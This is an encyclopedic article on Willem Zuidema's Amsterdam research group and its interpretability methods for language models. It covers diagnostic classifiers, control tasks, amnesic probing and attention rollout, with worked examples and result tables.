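# Jelle Zuidema and the Amsterdam school of language-model interpretability

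## Zuidema's group and the researchers it trained

Willem Zuidema, who goes by Jelle, is an associate professor at the University of Amsterdam who works on natural language processing, explainable AI and cognitive modelling. Since the mid-2010s, much of his research has been on interpretability, which explains a neural network's behaviour by examining what it computes internally or which inputs it relies on. Programmers don't write the rules a network follows. It learns them in training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers, so researchers have to investigate the network to find out why it produced a particular sentence. Zuidema and his students (the Amsterdam group) have developed several methods for doing this, including diagnostic classifiers, which test what information a network's internal states contain, and attention rollout, which estimates how information travels between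 the words of a sentence.

### From language evolution to neural networks

Zuidema began by studying how human language evolved. By his own account, he was first at the Sony Computer Science Laboratory in Paris and the Artificial Intelligence Lab of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, and then, from 2002 to 2004, at a University of Edinburgh research unit on language evolution and computation. His Edinburgh thesis was titled "The Major Transitions in the Evolution of Language", according to ILLC's *People* page. He moved to Amsterdam in 2004, received his doctorate in 2005, and also spent time in a behavioural biology group in Leiden in 2007–2008.

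Parsing, the task of working out the grammatical structure of a sentence, connects this work to neural networks. Zuidema wanted models of parsing that a brain could plausibly implement. He and Gideon Borensztajn published work on neural parsing in 2008, well before neural networks became standard in the field. He and his doctoral student Phong Le then worked on networks that process a sentence along the branches of its grammatical tree instead of from left to right. Their TreeLSTM appeared in 2015, at the same time as similar designs from groups at Stanford and in Montreal.

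The turn to interpretability came out of the same cognitive interest, since researchers have to understand a network before it can help explain how people process language. In *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing*, Dieuwke Hupkes (2020) recalls that her project began in 2015, before transformers, the design behind today's language models, existed. She planned to build a neurally plausible semantic parser, a system that would combine symbolic knowledge of grammar with neural networks. The thesis she defended five years later instead examined what trained networks had learned about grammatical structure and how researchers could tell. *Willem Zuidema*, a profile from BrIAS, the Brussels institute where he was a senior fellow in 2025, also dates the start of his interpretability work to 2015. The first paper on diagnostic classification, which he wrote with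 Sara Veldhoen and Hupkes, followed in 2016. Zuidema's latest work extends to speech models and to "concept bottlenecks", networks that must pass their decisions through concepts a person can read.

### The institute, the lab and the consortium

Zuidema works at the university's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation (ILLC), which brings together logicians, linguists, philosophers and computer scientists. Because of this mix, its doctoral students may take their degrees in different faculties even when their topics are closely related. Hupkes took hers in the science faculty, and Oskar van der Wal, a later student with a similar topic, took his in the humanities. Zuidema directs the ILLC's Cognition, Language and Computation lab, which is the Amsterdam group in the narrow sense.

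InDeep is a research consortium on interpreting deep learning models for text and sound. Zuidema is the project leader, and the nine principal investigators come from five Dutch universities: the University of Amsterdam, the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, Tilburg, Groningen and Radboud University in Nijmegen. InDeep received 2 million euros from the Dutch Research Council (NWO) for a planned period from mid-2021 to mid-2026, plus contributions in kind from partners such as the telecom company KPN, the consultancy Deloitte and the music service Chordify. The partners matter to the research design because the consortium set out to compare interpretability techniques by how useful they are on real tasks, such as giving the user of a legal text-mining system meaningful feedback on its output, or letting users correct a speech recogniser that struggles with their accent.

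### What a language model computes

The lab's theses all concern the same few objects, and the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" is enough to introduce them.

A language model estimates how probable a piece of text is and uses those estimates to continue it. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After "The keys to the cabinet", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. A model that has picked up English agreement should give "are" more probability than "is", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of such steps,

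P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁),

where the upright bar means "given".

The network first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers from a table it learned in training, and then transforms these lists step by step. The list that represents the input at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. If the model predicts "are" because the subject is plural, its hidden states must contain that information when it makes the prediction. But the information isn't labeled, and it may be spread across hundreds of numbers that each look meaningless. Most of the group's methods address this problem.

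Network designs differ in how the information gets from "keys" to the verb. A recurrent network processes tokens one at a time and carries a single hidden state forward. At step t it computes

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ),

where xₜ is the embedding of the current token and f is a function learned in training. Everything the network retains about the earlier words has to fit into hₜ₋₁, a list of fixed length, so the plural of "keys" must survive three further updates ("to", "the", "cabinet") before it is of any use. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network with learned gates that control what the state keeps, discards and passes on. Most of the group's early interpretability work is on LSTMs.

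In a Transformer, the representation at one position can draw directly on those at other positions. The component responsible is attention. For each position i, an attention head computes a set of weights αᵢⱼ that add up to 1, and then forms the weighted sum

Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ,

where vⱼ is a list of numbers that the head derives from position j. An attention weight is thus the share that one position gives to another. If a head at "cabinet" gives "keys" a weight of 0.7, most of what it passes on comes from "keys", with no intervening words to survive. Each layer has several heads, followed by a small network that processes every position separately, and a model stacks many such layers. In models like GPT-2 a head can use only the current and earlier tokens. In models like BERT it can use the words on both sides.

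Attention weights are easy to print out and look like an explanation of what the model relied on. Two of Zuidema's students, Samira Abnar and Hosein Mohebbi, studied whether they really are one.

### Four Amsterdam theses

Zuidema was a promotor, or the equivalent, for four doctoral theses on how neural networks process language. In the Dutch system, a promotor is the supervisor formally responsible for a thesis, and a thesis can have more than one. A copromotor is a second supervisor who shares the daily guidance.

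| Researcher | Thesis | Defence | Formal supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dieuwke Hupkes | *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing* | 17 June 2020 | Promotores: Zuidema and Rens Bod |
| Samira Abnar | *Inductive Biases For Learning Natural Language* | 24 April 2023 | Promotor: Zuidema; copromotor: Wilker Aziz |
| Jaap Jumelet | *Finding Structure in Language Models* | December 2024 | Supervisor: Zuidema; co-supervisor: Raquel Fernández |
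| Oskar van der Wal | *Taking a Step Back: Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Language Models* | 29 April 2026 | Promotores: Zuidema and Katrin Schulz |

Hupkes came from physics and could barely program when she took Zuidema's course in natural language processing. In her acknowledgements, she recalls getting stuck on the second assignment and deciding to drop out. Zuidema called her into his office, said he would be sad to see her go, and let the assignment pass. She also thanks him for leaving her free to develop her own ideas even when that did not serve his interests. Her thesis covers networks trained on artificial languages, such as arithmetic expressed in words, and on natural text. It also gives the group's fullest early treatment of diagnostic classification. She later moved to Meta.

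Abnar studied inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make a network more likely to learn one generalisation than another from the same data. The ILLC's *24 April 2023, PhD Defense, Samira Abnar* (2023) describes her dissertation on LSTMs, Transformers and other deep language models, with connections to the cognitive neuroscience of language. She was also first author of the 2020 paper with Zuidema on attention rollout.

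### Jumelet and structural priming

In his University of Amsterdam thesis, *Finding Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet asks whether language models understand grammatical structure in a way that resembles human understanding. One of his approaches borrows an experiment from psychology. People who have just heard "The teacher gave a book to the student" are more likely to say "The chef sold a cake to the neighbour", which has the same structure, than "The chef sold the neighbour a cake". Psychologists call this structural priming and treat it as evidence that speakers mentally represent a sentence's structure separately from its words.

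A language model makes the experiment easy to run, because its probabilities are open to inspection. The researcher takes a target sentence T and measures its probability twice: after a prime with the same structure, and after a prime that expresses the same content with the other structure. The difference

log P(T | same structure) − log P(T | other structure)

is positive if the model shows priming. Suppose, with invented figures, that the target has a probability of two in a million after the matching prime and one in a million after the other. The difference is then log 2, or about 0.69.

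Simpler explanations are hard to rule out. Language models readily repeat words from their context, so a prime about a chef and a cake would raise the probability of a target about a chef and a cake regardless of the grammar. Prime and target therefore need different nouns and verbs. Even then, the word "to" appears in both sentences of the example above, and that repetition alone could produce part of the effect. A positive score supports a claim about abstract structure only after further checks on what causes it.

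Priming is one of three lines of research in Jumelet's thesis. He also related what models know about phenomena such as adjective order to their training data, and built synthetic languages of increasing complexity whose true grammar the experimenter knows. Overall, he concluded that models show grammatical behaviours "remarkably similar to those found in humans", in the words of the award citation (*Jaap Jumelet*) from EurAI, the European AI association. EurAI gave the thesis its 2025 dissertation award after a jury of 23 fellows considered 17 submissions from 12 countries. The Benelux Association for Artificial Intelligence also gave it its own award for 2026. The EurAI jury praised a framework for evaluating interpretability methods as well as the findings about grammar, which is some evidence that specialists outside Amsterdam value the group's concern with testing its own tools.

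### Van der Wal and the measurement of bias

Language models reproduce stereotypes, and developers publish scores intended to measure how badly. In *Taking a Step Back*, van der Wal (2026) asks whether the scores actually measure this.

Hungarian, for example, uses the pronoun "ő" for both "he" and "she", and translation models tend to render the Hungarian for "ő is a nurse" as "She is a nurse" and "ő is a scientist" as "He is a scientist". Researchers can count such cases, but Van der Wal defines a model's bias as a latent property, which they can't observe directly and must infer from outputs or internal states. Psychologists have the same problem with intelligence or anxiety, and over a century they developed psychometrics to deal with it. Van der Wal and his co-authors applied its two main requirements to bias tests.

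A test should first be reliable, meaning that it gives about the same result under changes that ought not to matter, such as rewording the questions without altering their meaning. It should also be valid, meaning that the score reflects the intended property. Two tests of gender bias should agree with each other (convergent validity), and neither should mainly measure some other property, such as the model's general command of English (divergent validity). The test items should cover the concept as well, since a test that consists only of occupations leaves out most of what people mean by sexism.

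As an example of what goes wrong, Van der Wal cites the model card, or public data sheet, that Google issued with its Gemma 1.0 models in 2024. The card lists results on well-known bias and safety tests for two models, one with two billion parameters (2B) and one with seven billion (7B).

| Test | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 6.86 | 7.90 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 45.82 | 51.33 |
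| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | 62.58 | 92.54 |
| Winogender | 51.25 | 54.17 |
| TruthfulQA | 44.84 | 31.81 |

According to the card, the results fall within acceptable thresholds for Google's internal policies. Van der Wal objects that the card does not explain what the values represent or how Google set the thresholds. The larger model scores 30 points higher than the smaller one on BBQ and 13 points lower on TruthfulQA, and a reader cannot tell from the table alone whether it is fairer, less fair or merely better at one format of question. He credits Google with being open about the numbers but complains that they cannot guide a decision.

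Bias measurements can also be unreliable. In earlier work with Zeerak Talat and others, van der Wal found that bias tests written for English often fail in translation, and that small changes in the wording of a prompt or the choice of social groups can alter the results drastically. Measurements taken inside the model can be unreliable too. A classifier may find gender information in the hidden states that doesn't affect the biased output, or miss information that does, and the result can depend on the layer and the type of classifier. This criticism comes from a member of the Amsterdam group and applies directly to the methods for which the group is best known.

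The framework lets researchers check a bias test but does not supply one that passes. Van der Wal's other chapters go some way towards providing one. Clinical experts wrote realistic patient notes and reviewed the models' responses to them, and further experiments track how gender bias emerges in training and locate components of GPT-2 responsible for it. He has since moved to the EU AI Office in Brussels, which oversees general-purpose AI models under the European AI Act. The programme for ILLC's workshop *Measuring and mitigating bias in AI*, held on the day of his defence, lists him at both the university and the AI Office.

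### Mohebbi and the current doctoral students

Hosein Mohebbi often appears alongside these four, but he was a doctoral candidate at Tilburg University. According to his curriculum vitae, he began his doctorate in November 2021, supervised by Afra Alishahi and Grzegorz Chrupała of Tilburg and by Zuidema. InDeep connected him to Zuidema. He wrote at least four papers with Zuidema, including the one that introduced Value Zeroing, a way of measuring how much each word contributes to another's representation. Another of their papers, on how speech models distinguish words that sound the same, won an Outstanding Paper Award at EMNLP 2023, a leading conference in the field.

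It is unclear whether Mohebbi has defended his thesis. He expected to finish in 2025, but according to InDeep's *Events* page, the first InDeep candidate to complete a doctorate was Gabriele Sarti of Groningen, on 11 December of that year. Mohebbi co-organises BlackboxNLP, the main workshop on interpreting language models. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026) lists him as an AI researcher at the company Whispp and a postdoc at the University of Amsterdam, but the website of BlackboxNLP (2026) still lists him as a PhD candidate at Tilburg. Postdocs have usually defended already, but neither page mentions a defence.

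Zuidema's other doctoral students include Marianne de Heer Kloots and Charlotte Pouw, who study speech models; Angela van Sprang, who works on mechanistic interpretability; and Marcel Vélez, who works on music. All four have at least one other supervisor. Zuidema helps supervise three of the seven doctoral students on InDeep's *PhD Students* page.

### How much credit belongs to one supervisor

Every thesis in this record has a second supervisor, and two of the four Amsterdam theses have two promotores of equal standing. Zuidema's name on a title page is therefore good evidence that he guided the work, but weak evidence that a given idea was his. Van der Wal is unusually explicit about who did what. He describes the senior researchers' part in most chapters as high-level guidance, shares first authorship of the measurement framework with Dominik Bachmann, and traces the chapter on locating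 gender bias to a student course project that he supervised.

Students also learned from people other than their formal supervisors. Hupkes credits her colleague Elia Bruni with reviving her wish to stay in research. Van der Wal thanks Hupkes and Bruni for their influence during his master's thesis, and Stella Biderman of the open-source research group EleutherAI for her mentorship during an internship. He worked with EleutherAI on Pythia, a family of language models made for studying how models change during training, and later led a follow-up that covers fifty training runs.

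## Diagnostic classifiers: testing what a network's hidden states encode

A recurrent network that predicts "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" must have kept the information that "keys" is plural somewhere in its hidden state. Diagnostic classification tests whether hidden states contain this kind of information. Researchers run the network on many sentences, save its hidden states as lists of numbers, and train a second, much smaller model to predict a property, such as singular or plural, from those numbers alone. If the small model does well on new sentences, the hidden states contain information about the property. Zuidema's group called the small model a diagnostic classifier, though most researchers now call it a probe.

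An older approach was to plot individual units. Andrej Karpathy and colleagues found a unit that tracked whether the text was inside quotation marks. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2018) also plotted units in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*. Their network had only fifteen units, and a few seemed to react to minus signs, but it was hard to conclude anything definite from the plots. Plots of single units also miss information that is spread over several. A probe reads all the units together, and researchers can compare its accuracy.

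### Two ways to do a sum

The method first appeared in a workshop paper, *Diagnostic Classifiers*, in which Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema (2016) studied arithmetic spelled out in words, such as "( five minus ( two plus three ) )". The vocabulary consists of the whole numbers from −10 to 10, "plus", "minus" and brackets, and the meaning of an expression is its result. Such expressions can be solved without a neural network, but the experimenters knew exactly what each one meant and could write down different ways of working it out.

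They considered two. A system with a recursive strategy works out each bracket separately. It sets the earlier result aside when a bracket opens and combines the two when the bracket closes. A system with a cumulative strategy (the 2016 paper calls it "incremental") keeps a running total and adds or subtracts each number as it arrives. It has to remember whether it is currently adding or subtracting, because a minus in front of a bracket reverses the signs inside. For (5 − (2 + 3)) both strategies end at 0, but they pass through different values:

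| Symbol read | ( | 5 | − | ( | 2 | + | 3 | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recursive | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

After the "2", the cumulative total is 5 − 2 = 3, while the recursive result is 2, with the 5 in storage. Each row is a hypothesis about what the network tracks, which a probe can test.

For the 2018 version, the group trained 20 simple recurrent networks and 20 gated recurrent units (GRUs), which control their memory with learned gates much as LSTMs do. The training set had 15,000 expressions, with 3,000 at each length of one, two, four, five and seven numbers. The test expressions had up to nine numbers and included lengths not in the training set. Three of the simple networks learned no structure, and it was unclear what the others had learned. Most of the GRUs generalised well, with errors that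 grew slowly as the expressions got longer. The group also trained tree-shaped networks, but that design forces a recursive computation, so there was no strategy to discover.

The researchers then froze the best GRU and ran it on expressions. At each symbol t they recorded the hidden state hₜ and paired it with the value zₜ that a strategy predicts at that point. The probe was a linear model,

ẑₜ = w · hₜ + b,

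where training adjusts only w and b to bring the prediction ẑₜ close to zₜ. They trained one such probe for each strategy's results, and a third to predict whether the network was in adding or subtracting mode. They kept the probes linear on purpose. A more powerful one might have found the individual numbers in the hidden state and done the sum itself.

Across 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the probes' predictions correlated with their targets at 0.95 for the cumulative strategy and 0.52 for the recursive one. The mode probe was right 98 to 100 percent of the time on expressions with up to five numbers, and 93 percent on those with nine. The two strategies often predict the same value (at five of the nine symbols in the table above), so even a purely cumulative network could produce some correlation with the recursive values. A researcher who had tested only the recursive strategy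 might therefore have reported partial support for it.

The fit was imperfect, as the cumulative probes did very well on left-branching expressions like ((5 − 7) − 2) but poorly on right-branching ones like (5 − (7 − 2)). In 2016 the group thought this was to be expected, since right-branching expressions place more demand on memory. By 2018 they considered it inconsistent with the strategy as they had formulated it, which needs its stored modes for left-branching expressions but not for right-branching ones.

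In her thesis, Hupkes used more probes and found that the hidden states also encoded whether the network was inside the scope of a minus, and how many brackets had to close before that scope ended. This fits a shortcut in which the network stores something only after a minus sign, so left-branching expressions need almost no storage. The probe's weights suggested that several units shared the information about minus scope, but when she tested the units one at a time, a single one predicted it almost perfectly. This is a reason to be careful when interpreting such weights.

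### Changing the hidden state

This evidence is correlational, since the running total might be readable from the hidden state without playing any part in the network's answer. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), a team that included Hupkes and Zuidema, addressed this problem in *Under the Hood*, this time with a language model trained on ordinary English. They used an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, which Kristina Gulordava and colleagues had used to study subject-verb agreement. The model passes an agreement test if it gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one. The hard cases contain an attractor, a noun between the subject and verb that differs from the subject in number, like "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet are".

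The team trained probes to predict whether the verb was singular or plural from each part of the LSTM. In the upper layer's memory cell, the probe's accuracy was 91 percent on sentences where the model chose the right verb and 65 percent where it chose the wrong one. So when the model made a mistake, its information about the verb's number was often damaged as well.

To find out when the errors arose, they trained a separate probe for each position in the sentence and tested every probe at every other position. Probes trained at the subject did poorly at later positions, while those trained on the words between the subject and the verb worked fairly well at one another's positions. The model seems to encode number in one way at the subject and in another, more stable way from there until the verb. In the sentences the model got wrong, the probes were already less accurate at the subject and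 the word after it, before any attractor had appeared.

The team therefore intervened at the subject. They paused the LSTM there and had the probe predict singular or plural. They measured the probe's error E against the correct answer and worked out how E would change with each number in the hidden state. They then moved the state a small step in the direction that reduces the error,

h ← h − 0.5 × ∂E/∂h,

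did the same for the memory cell, and let the LSTM read the rest of the sentence. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the original model slightly preferred "suggest", with a score of −5.70 against −5.75 for "suggests" (closer to zero is more probable). After the intervention the scores were −6.44 and −5.69. The model's predictions for the other words barely changed.

On the full test, accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 percent on 41 natural sentences, a gain of only about three correct answers. On 369 nonsense sentences with the same grammar, it rose from 70.7 to 75.6 percent, or about eighteen more correct answers. The team supplied the right answer in every case, so this isn't a way to improve a language model in practice. But it is evidence that the LSTM uses at least some of the information the probe detects, since a small change guided by the probe altered the choice of verb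 several words later.

### When the probe learns the task itself

Hupkes and colleagues had warned that a complex probe might infer features that the network does not use. Hewitt and Liang (2019) found a way to measure the danger in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Suppose that a probe predicts parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeps it fixed, so that "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it occurs. No grammar can help with this. The probe has to memorise which word goes with which tag. Hewitt and Liang then define

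selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They tried this on the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, with 45 part-of-speech tags.

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the large probe does almost as well on random tags, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo has learned parts of speech. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer only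 because individual words are easier to identify there.

Control tasks also have problems. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new type of probe scored 74.5 percent on random tags. It was the least selective probe in the study according to the selectivity formula, although the other tests suggested the opposite. The paper reasonably questions the assumption that hidden states can't contain the answers to a random task, since a hidden state that identifies the word also determines any tag that depends only on the word. Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) adds that it is unclear how to build control tasks for properties of whole sentences.

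Researchers also disagree about whether probes should be simple. Belinkov describes an argument by Tiago Pimentel and colleagues that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a hidden state contains. That is true, but the amount of information may be the wrong thing to measure. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares a photograph of a lion with a printout of raw computer code for the same scene. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph would help a person who needs to run away. A simple probe measures how accessible the information is, which is usually closer to what researchers want to know about a network.

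### When the network ignores what the probe finds

Even a selective probe can find information the network never uses. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for this in *Amnesic Probing* by removing a property from BERT's hidden states and checking whether BERT got worse at predicting words. They trained a linear probe for the property, deleted the directions in the hidden state that the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

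BERT predicted about 94 percent of words correctly before any removal.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
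| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The part-of-speech results are the clearest evidence that BERT uses a property it encodes, since removing that information hurts its performance far more than removing random directions. A probe finds phrase boundaries easily, but BERT does no worse without them. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had essentially no correlation with how much the removal hurt performance.

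Some of these results are weaker than they look. To remove grammatical relations, the procedure deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many leaves almost nothing intact, whichever directions are chosen. The finding about phrase boundaries comes from a setting in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, removing information about phrase ends lowered BERT's score by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random directions. It is also possible that BERT uses the information in earlier layers.

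This study is compatible with *Under the Hood*, although Belinkov presents it as contradicting that paper. An LSTM can use the number of the subject even if BERT's last layer doesn't use phrase boundaries. The later study shows that a network doesn't necessarily use a property just because a probe can read it, so researchers have to check each property separately.

Intervention is the right kind of check on whether a network uses a property, but it is not conclusive. Elazar and colleagues removed only what a linear probe can find, and removing one property may also remove others that tend to occur with it. When they removed a property at one layer, probes could sometimes read it better at a later one. Similarly, when the *Under the Hood* intervention makes a state "more plural", it may change other features that go with plurals. A successful intervention establishes that the network uses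 something in the part of the state that was changed, but whether this is the property the researcher had in mind remains partly a matter of interpretation.

### Who introduced probing

On his university page, Zuidema writes that in 2016 "we introduced Diagnostic Classification", which he says is also known as "probing". Equating the two overstates what was new in 2016. Belinkov traces the idea of probing to two studies from 2015, by Arne Köhn and by Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on word embeddings to predict properties of the words.

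Several groups extended the approach to other representations in 2016. In August, *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany and colleagues, 2016) proposed a general method for any model that represents sentences. In October, Alain and Bengio fitted linear classifiers to every layer of image-recognition networks, calling them "probes" and comparing them to thermometers. The Amsterdam workshop paper followed on 9 December. It cites none of this work, though the 2018 version acknowledges the similarity to Adi's method.

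Hupkes gives a more accurate account in her thesis, noting that other groups independently proposed similar techniques in the same year. The name "diagnostic classification" did come from Amsterdam, from a brainstorming session between Hupkes, Zuidema and Veldhoen. The group's more distinctive contribution was to turn whole strategies into step-by-step predictions and compare them, whereas most other early studies tested only whether a property was present.

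Other researchers used the name "diagnostic classifier" for a while. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018), a study of Basque, used diagnostic classifiers with two hidden layers, even though the Amsterdam group had recommended linear ones. In 2020 Elazar and colleagues still listed "diagnostic classification" as one of three names for the method, citing the Amsterdam journal paper.

### Probes in 2026

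Commercial AI systems now use probes, which need little extra computation because they reuse hidden states that the model computes anyway. Google has deployed them in Gemini to detect misuse, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's linear probes for harmful content, which make a prediction at every token while the model is still generating its response. Anthropic also uses probes to catch prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or email for an AI agent to read.

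A probe used for monitoring can be useful even if the model doesn't use the information it detects, but what the probe has learned matters a great deal. Kramár and colleagues found that existing probe designs performed poorly when moved from short inputs to long ones, and developed new designs to deal with this. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that probes trained in the standard way flag most harmless texts that resemble an attack. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a similar problem with probes for harmful requests, which carry over well from a model to its successors but flag 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sound harmful. These probes have partly learned the wording, and high accuracy on ordinary test data can hide this.

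Researchers still use control tasks to look for such shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when researchers insert them elsewhere. Early states work more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than the control, by an average of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

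These papers mostly credit others for the method. *Constitutional Classifiers++* cites Alain and Bengio and four later works when it introduces linear probes. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites a 2018 paper by Alexis Conneau and colleagues and a 2019 survey by Belinkov and James Glass. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) relies on Belinkov's later survey, and the chain-of-thought study takes its controls from Hewitt and Liang. None of these passages cites the Amsterdam papers. The connection is mostly indirect, through Belinkov, whose survey quotes the 2018 arithmetic study repeatedly and describes the *Under the Hood* intervention in detail.

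## Tracing how a Transformer combines information from different words

A probe can detect that the hidden state just before a verb encodes a plural subject, but not that this information came from the word "keys". Abnar and Zuidema (2020) explained in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* why a Transformer's attention weights, which seem the natural place to check, become misleading in higher layers.

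Before the first layer, each position holds information only about its own word. If "cabinet" then attends to "keys", its position holds a mixture of the two, which researchers call context mixing. Any position that attends to "cabinet" in the second layer also picks up some information from "keys". After several layers, every position may hold some information from every word, so a high attention weight on the "cabinet" position in layer five may partly reflect words other than "cabinet".

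### Attention rollout and attention flow

Attention rollout traces the mixture back to the input words by combining the weights of all the layers. One layer's weights form a matrix, with a row for each position and a column for each position it draws on. A layer has several heads, so the researcher first averages their matrices. The layer also has a residual connection, which adds each position's old representation to whatever attention brings in. To account for this, Abnar and Zuidema average the attention matrix Aₖ of layer k with the identity matrix I, in which every position gives a weight of 1 to itself:

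Âₖ = 0.5 Aₖ + 0.5 I.

For a model with m layers, the rollout is the matrix product

R = Âₘ × … × Â₂ × Â₁.

Take an invented model with two words and two layers. Each pair of numbers below gives the weights on positions 1 and 2.

| Position | Layer 1 attention | Layer 1 after averaging | Layer 2 attention | Layer 2 after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.25 |
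| Word 2 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.9 |

Rollout gives the first word a weight of 0.725 and the second 0.275, although word 1 seems to draw equally on both words in the top layer. Two routes lead from the top of position 1 down to the first input word. The route that stays at position 1 has a weight of 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, and the one through position 2 has 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, which add up to 0.725. Without the identity matrix, the result would have been 0.6 and 0.4, so the assumption about the residual connection accounts for more than half of the change from an equal split.

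Attention flow uses the same network of routes but treats the weights as the capacities of pipes. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the first word gets 0.75 + 0.2 = 0.95 and the second gets 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35. Dividing each by their total gives 0.73 and 0.27, which is close to the rollout. In larger models the routes share pipes, so calculating how much can get through requires a maximum-flow algorithm.

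To test both methods, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer Transformer to predict from the start of a sentence whether the next verb should be singular or plural. It was right 96 percent of the time. They then replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and measured the effect on the probability of the correct answer. This blank-out score estimates how much the model depended on the word. The table gives the average rank correlation between the blank-out scores and each attention measure across 2,000 sentences, where 1 means identical rankings.

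| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the top layer, rollout and flow agree with the blank-out scores clearly better than raw attention does. They also agree better with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word's embedding (0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow, against 0.46 for raw attention). But raw attention in the first layer, before any mixing has happened, agrees with the blank-out scores almost as well as rollout does at its best. It would have been enough for someone who only wanted to know which words mattered for this task.

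The evidence from a larger model is weak. On DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT fine-tuned to recognise positive and negative sentences, the top-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Abnar and Zuidema advised caution because rollout and flow make many simplifying assumptions. They also warned that in models like GPT-2, where a position can't draw on later words, both methods will favour the beginning of the text unless the researcher corrects for this.

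### What attention weights leave out

An attention head adds up value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, so a large weight on a very short vector contributes almost nothing. Rollout uses only the weights. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) instead measured the length of the weighted vectors, using BERT and 992 pairs of paragraphs from Wikipedia. BERT gives a lot of attention to the marker that separates two passages, but the larger the weight on this marker, the shorter its vector tends to be (a correlation of −0.69), so it adds little. Common words also contribute less because their vectors tend to be shorter (rarity and length have a correlation of 0.75), while the weights have almost no relation to how common a word is.

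Rollout also ignores the feed-forward network that follows attention in each layer, and the classifier at the end of the model. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) pointed out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that rollout produces the same map for every class. So for a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map is the same whether the researcher asks about the cat or the dog. Rollout also can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

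Their own method weights each attention matrix by its relevance to a chosen class. To compare the methods, they masked the pixels of ImageNet photographs, starting with those each method ranked most important. A ranking is better if masking makes the model's accuracy fall faster. They also checked how well each method's map of important pixels matched the outline of the object.

| Method | Accuracy while masking, area under the curve (lower is better) | Pixels correctly assigned to object or background (%) |
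|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 23.99 | 67.84 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 73.54 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 17.03 | 79.70 |

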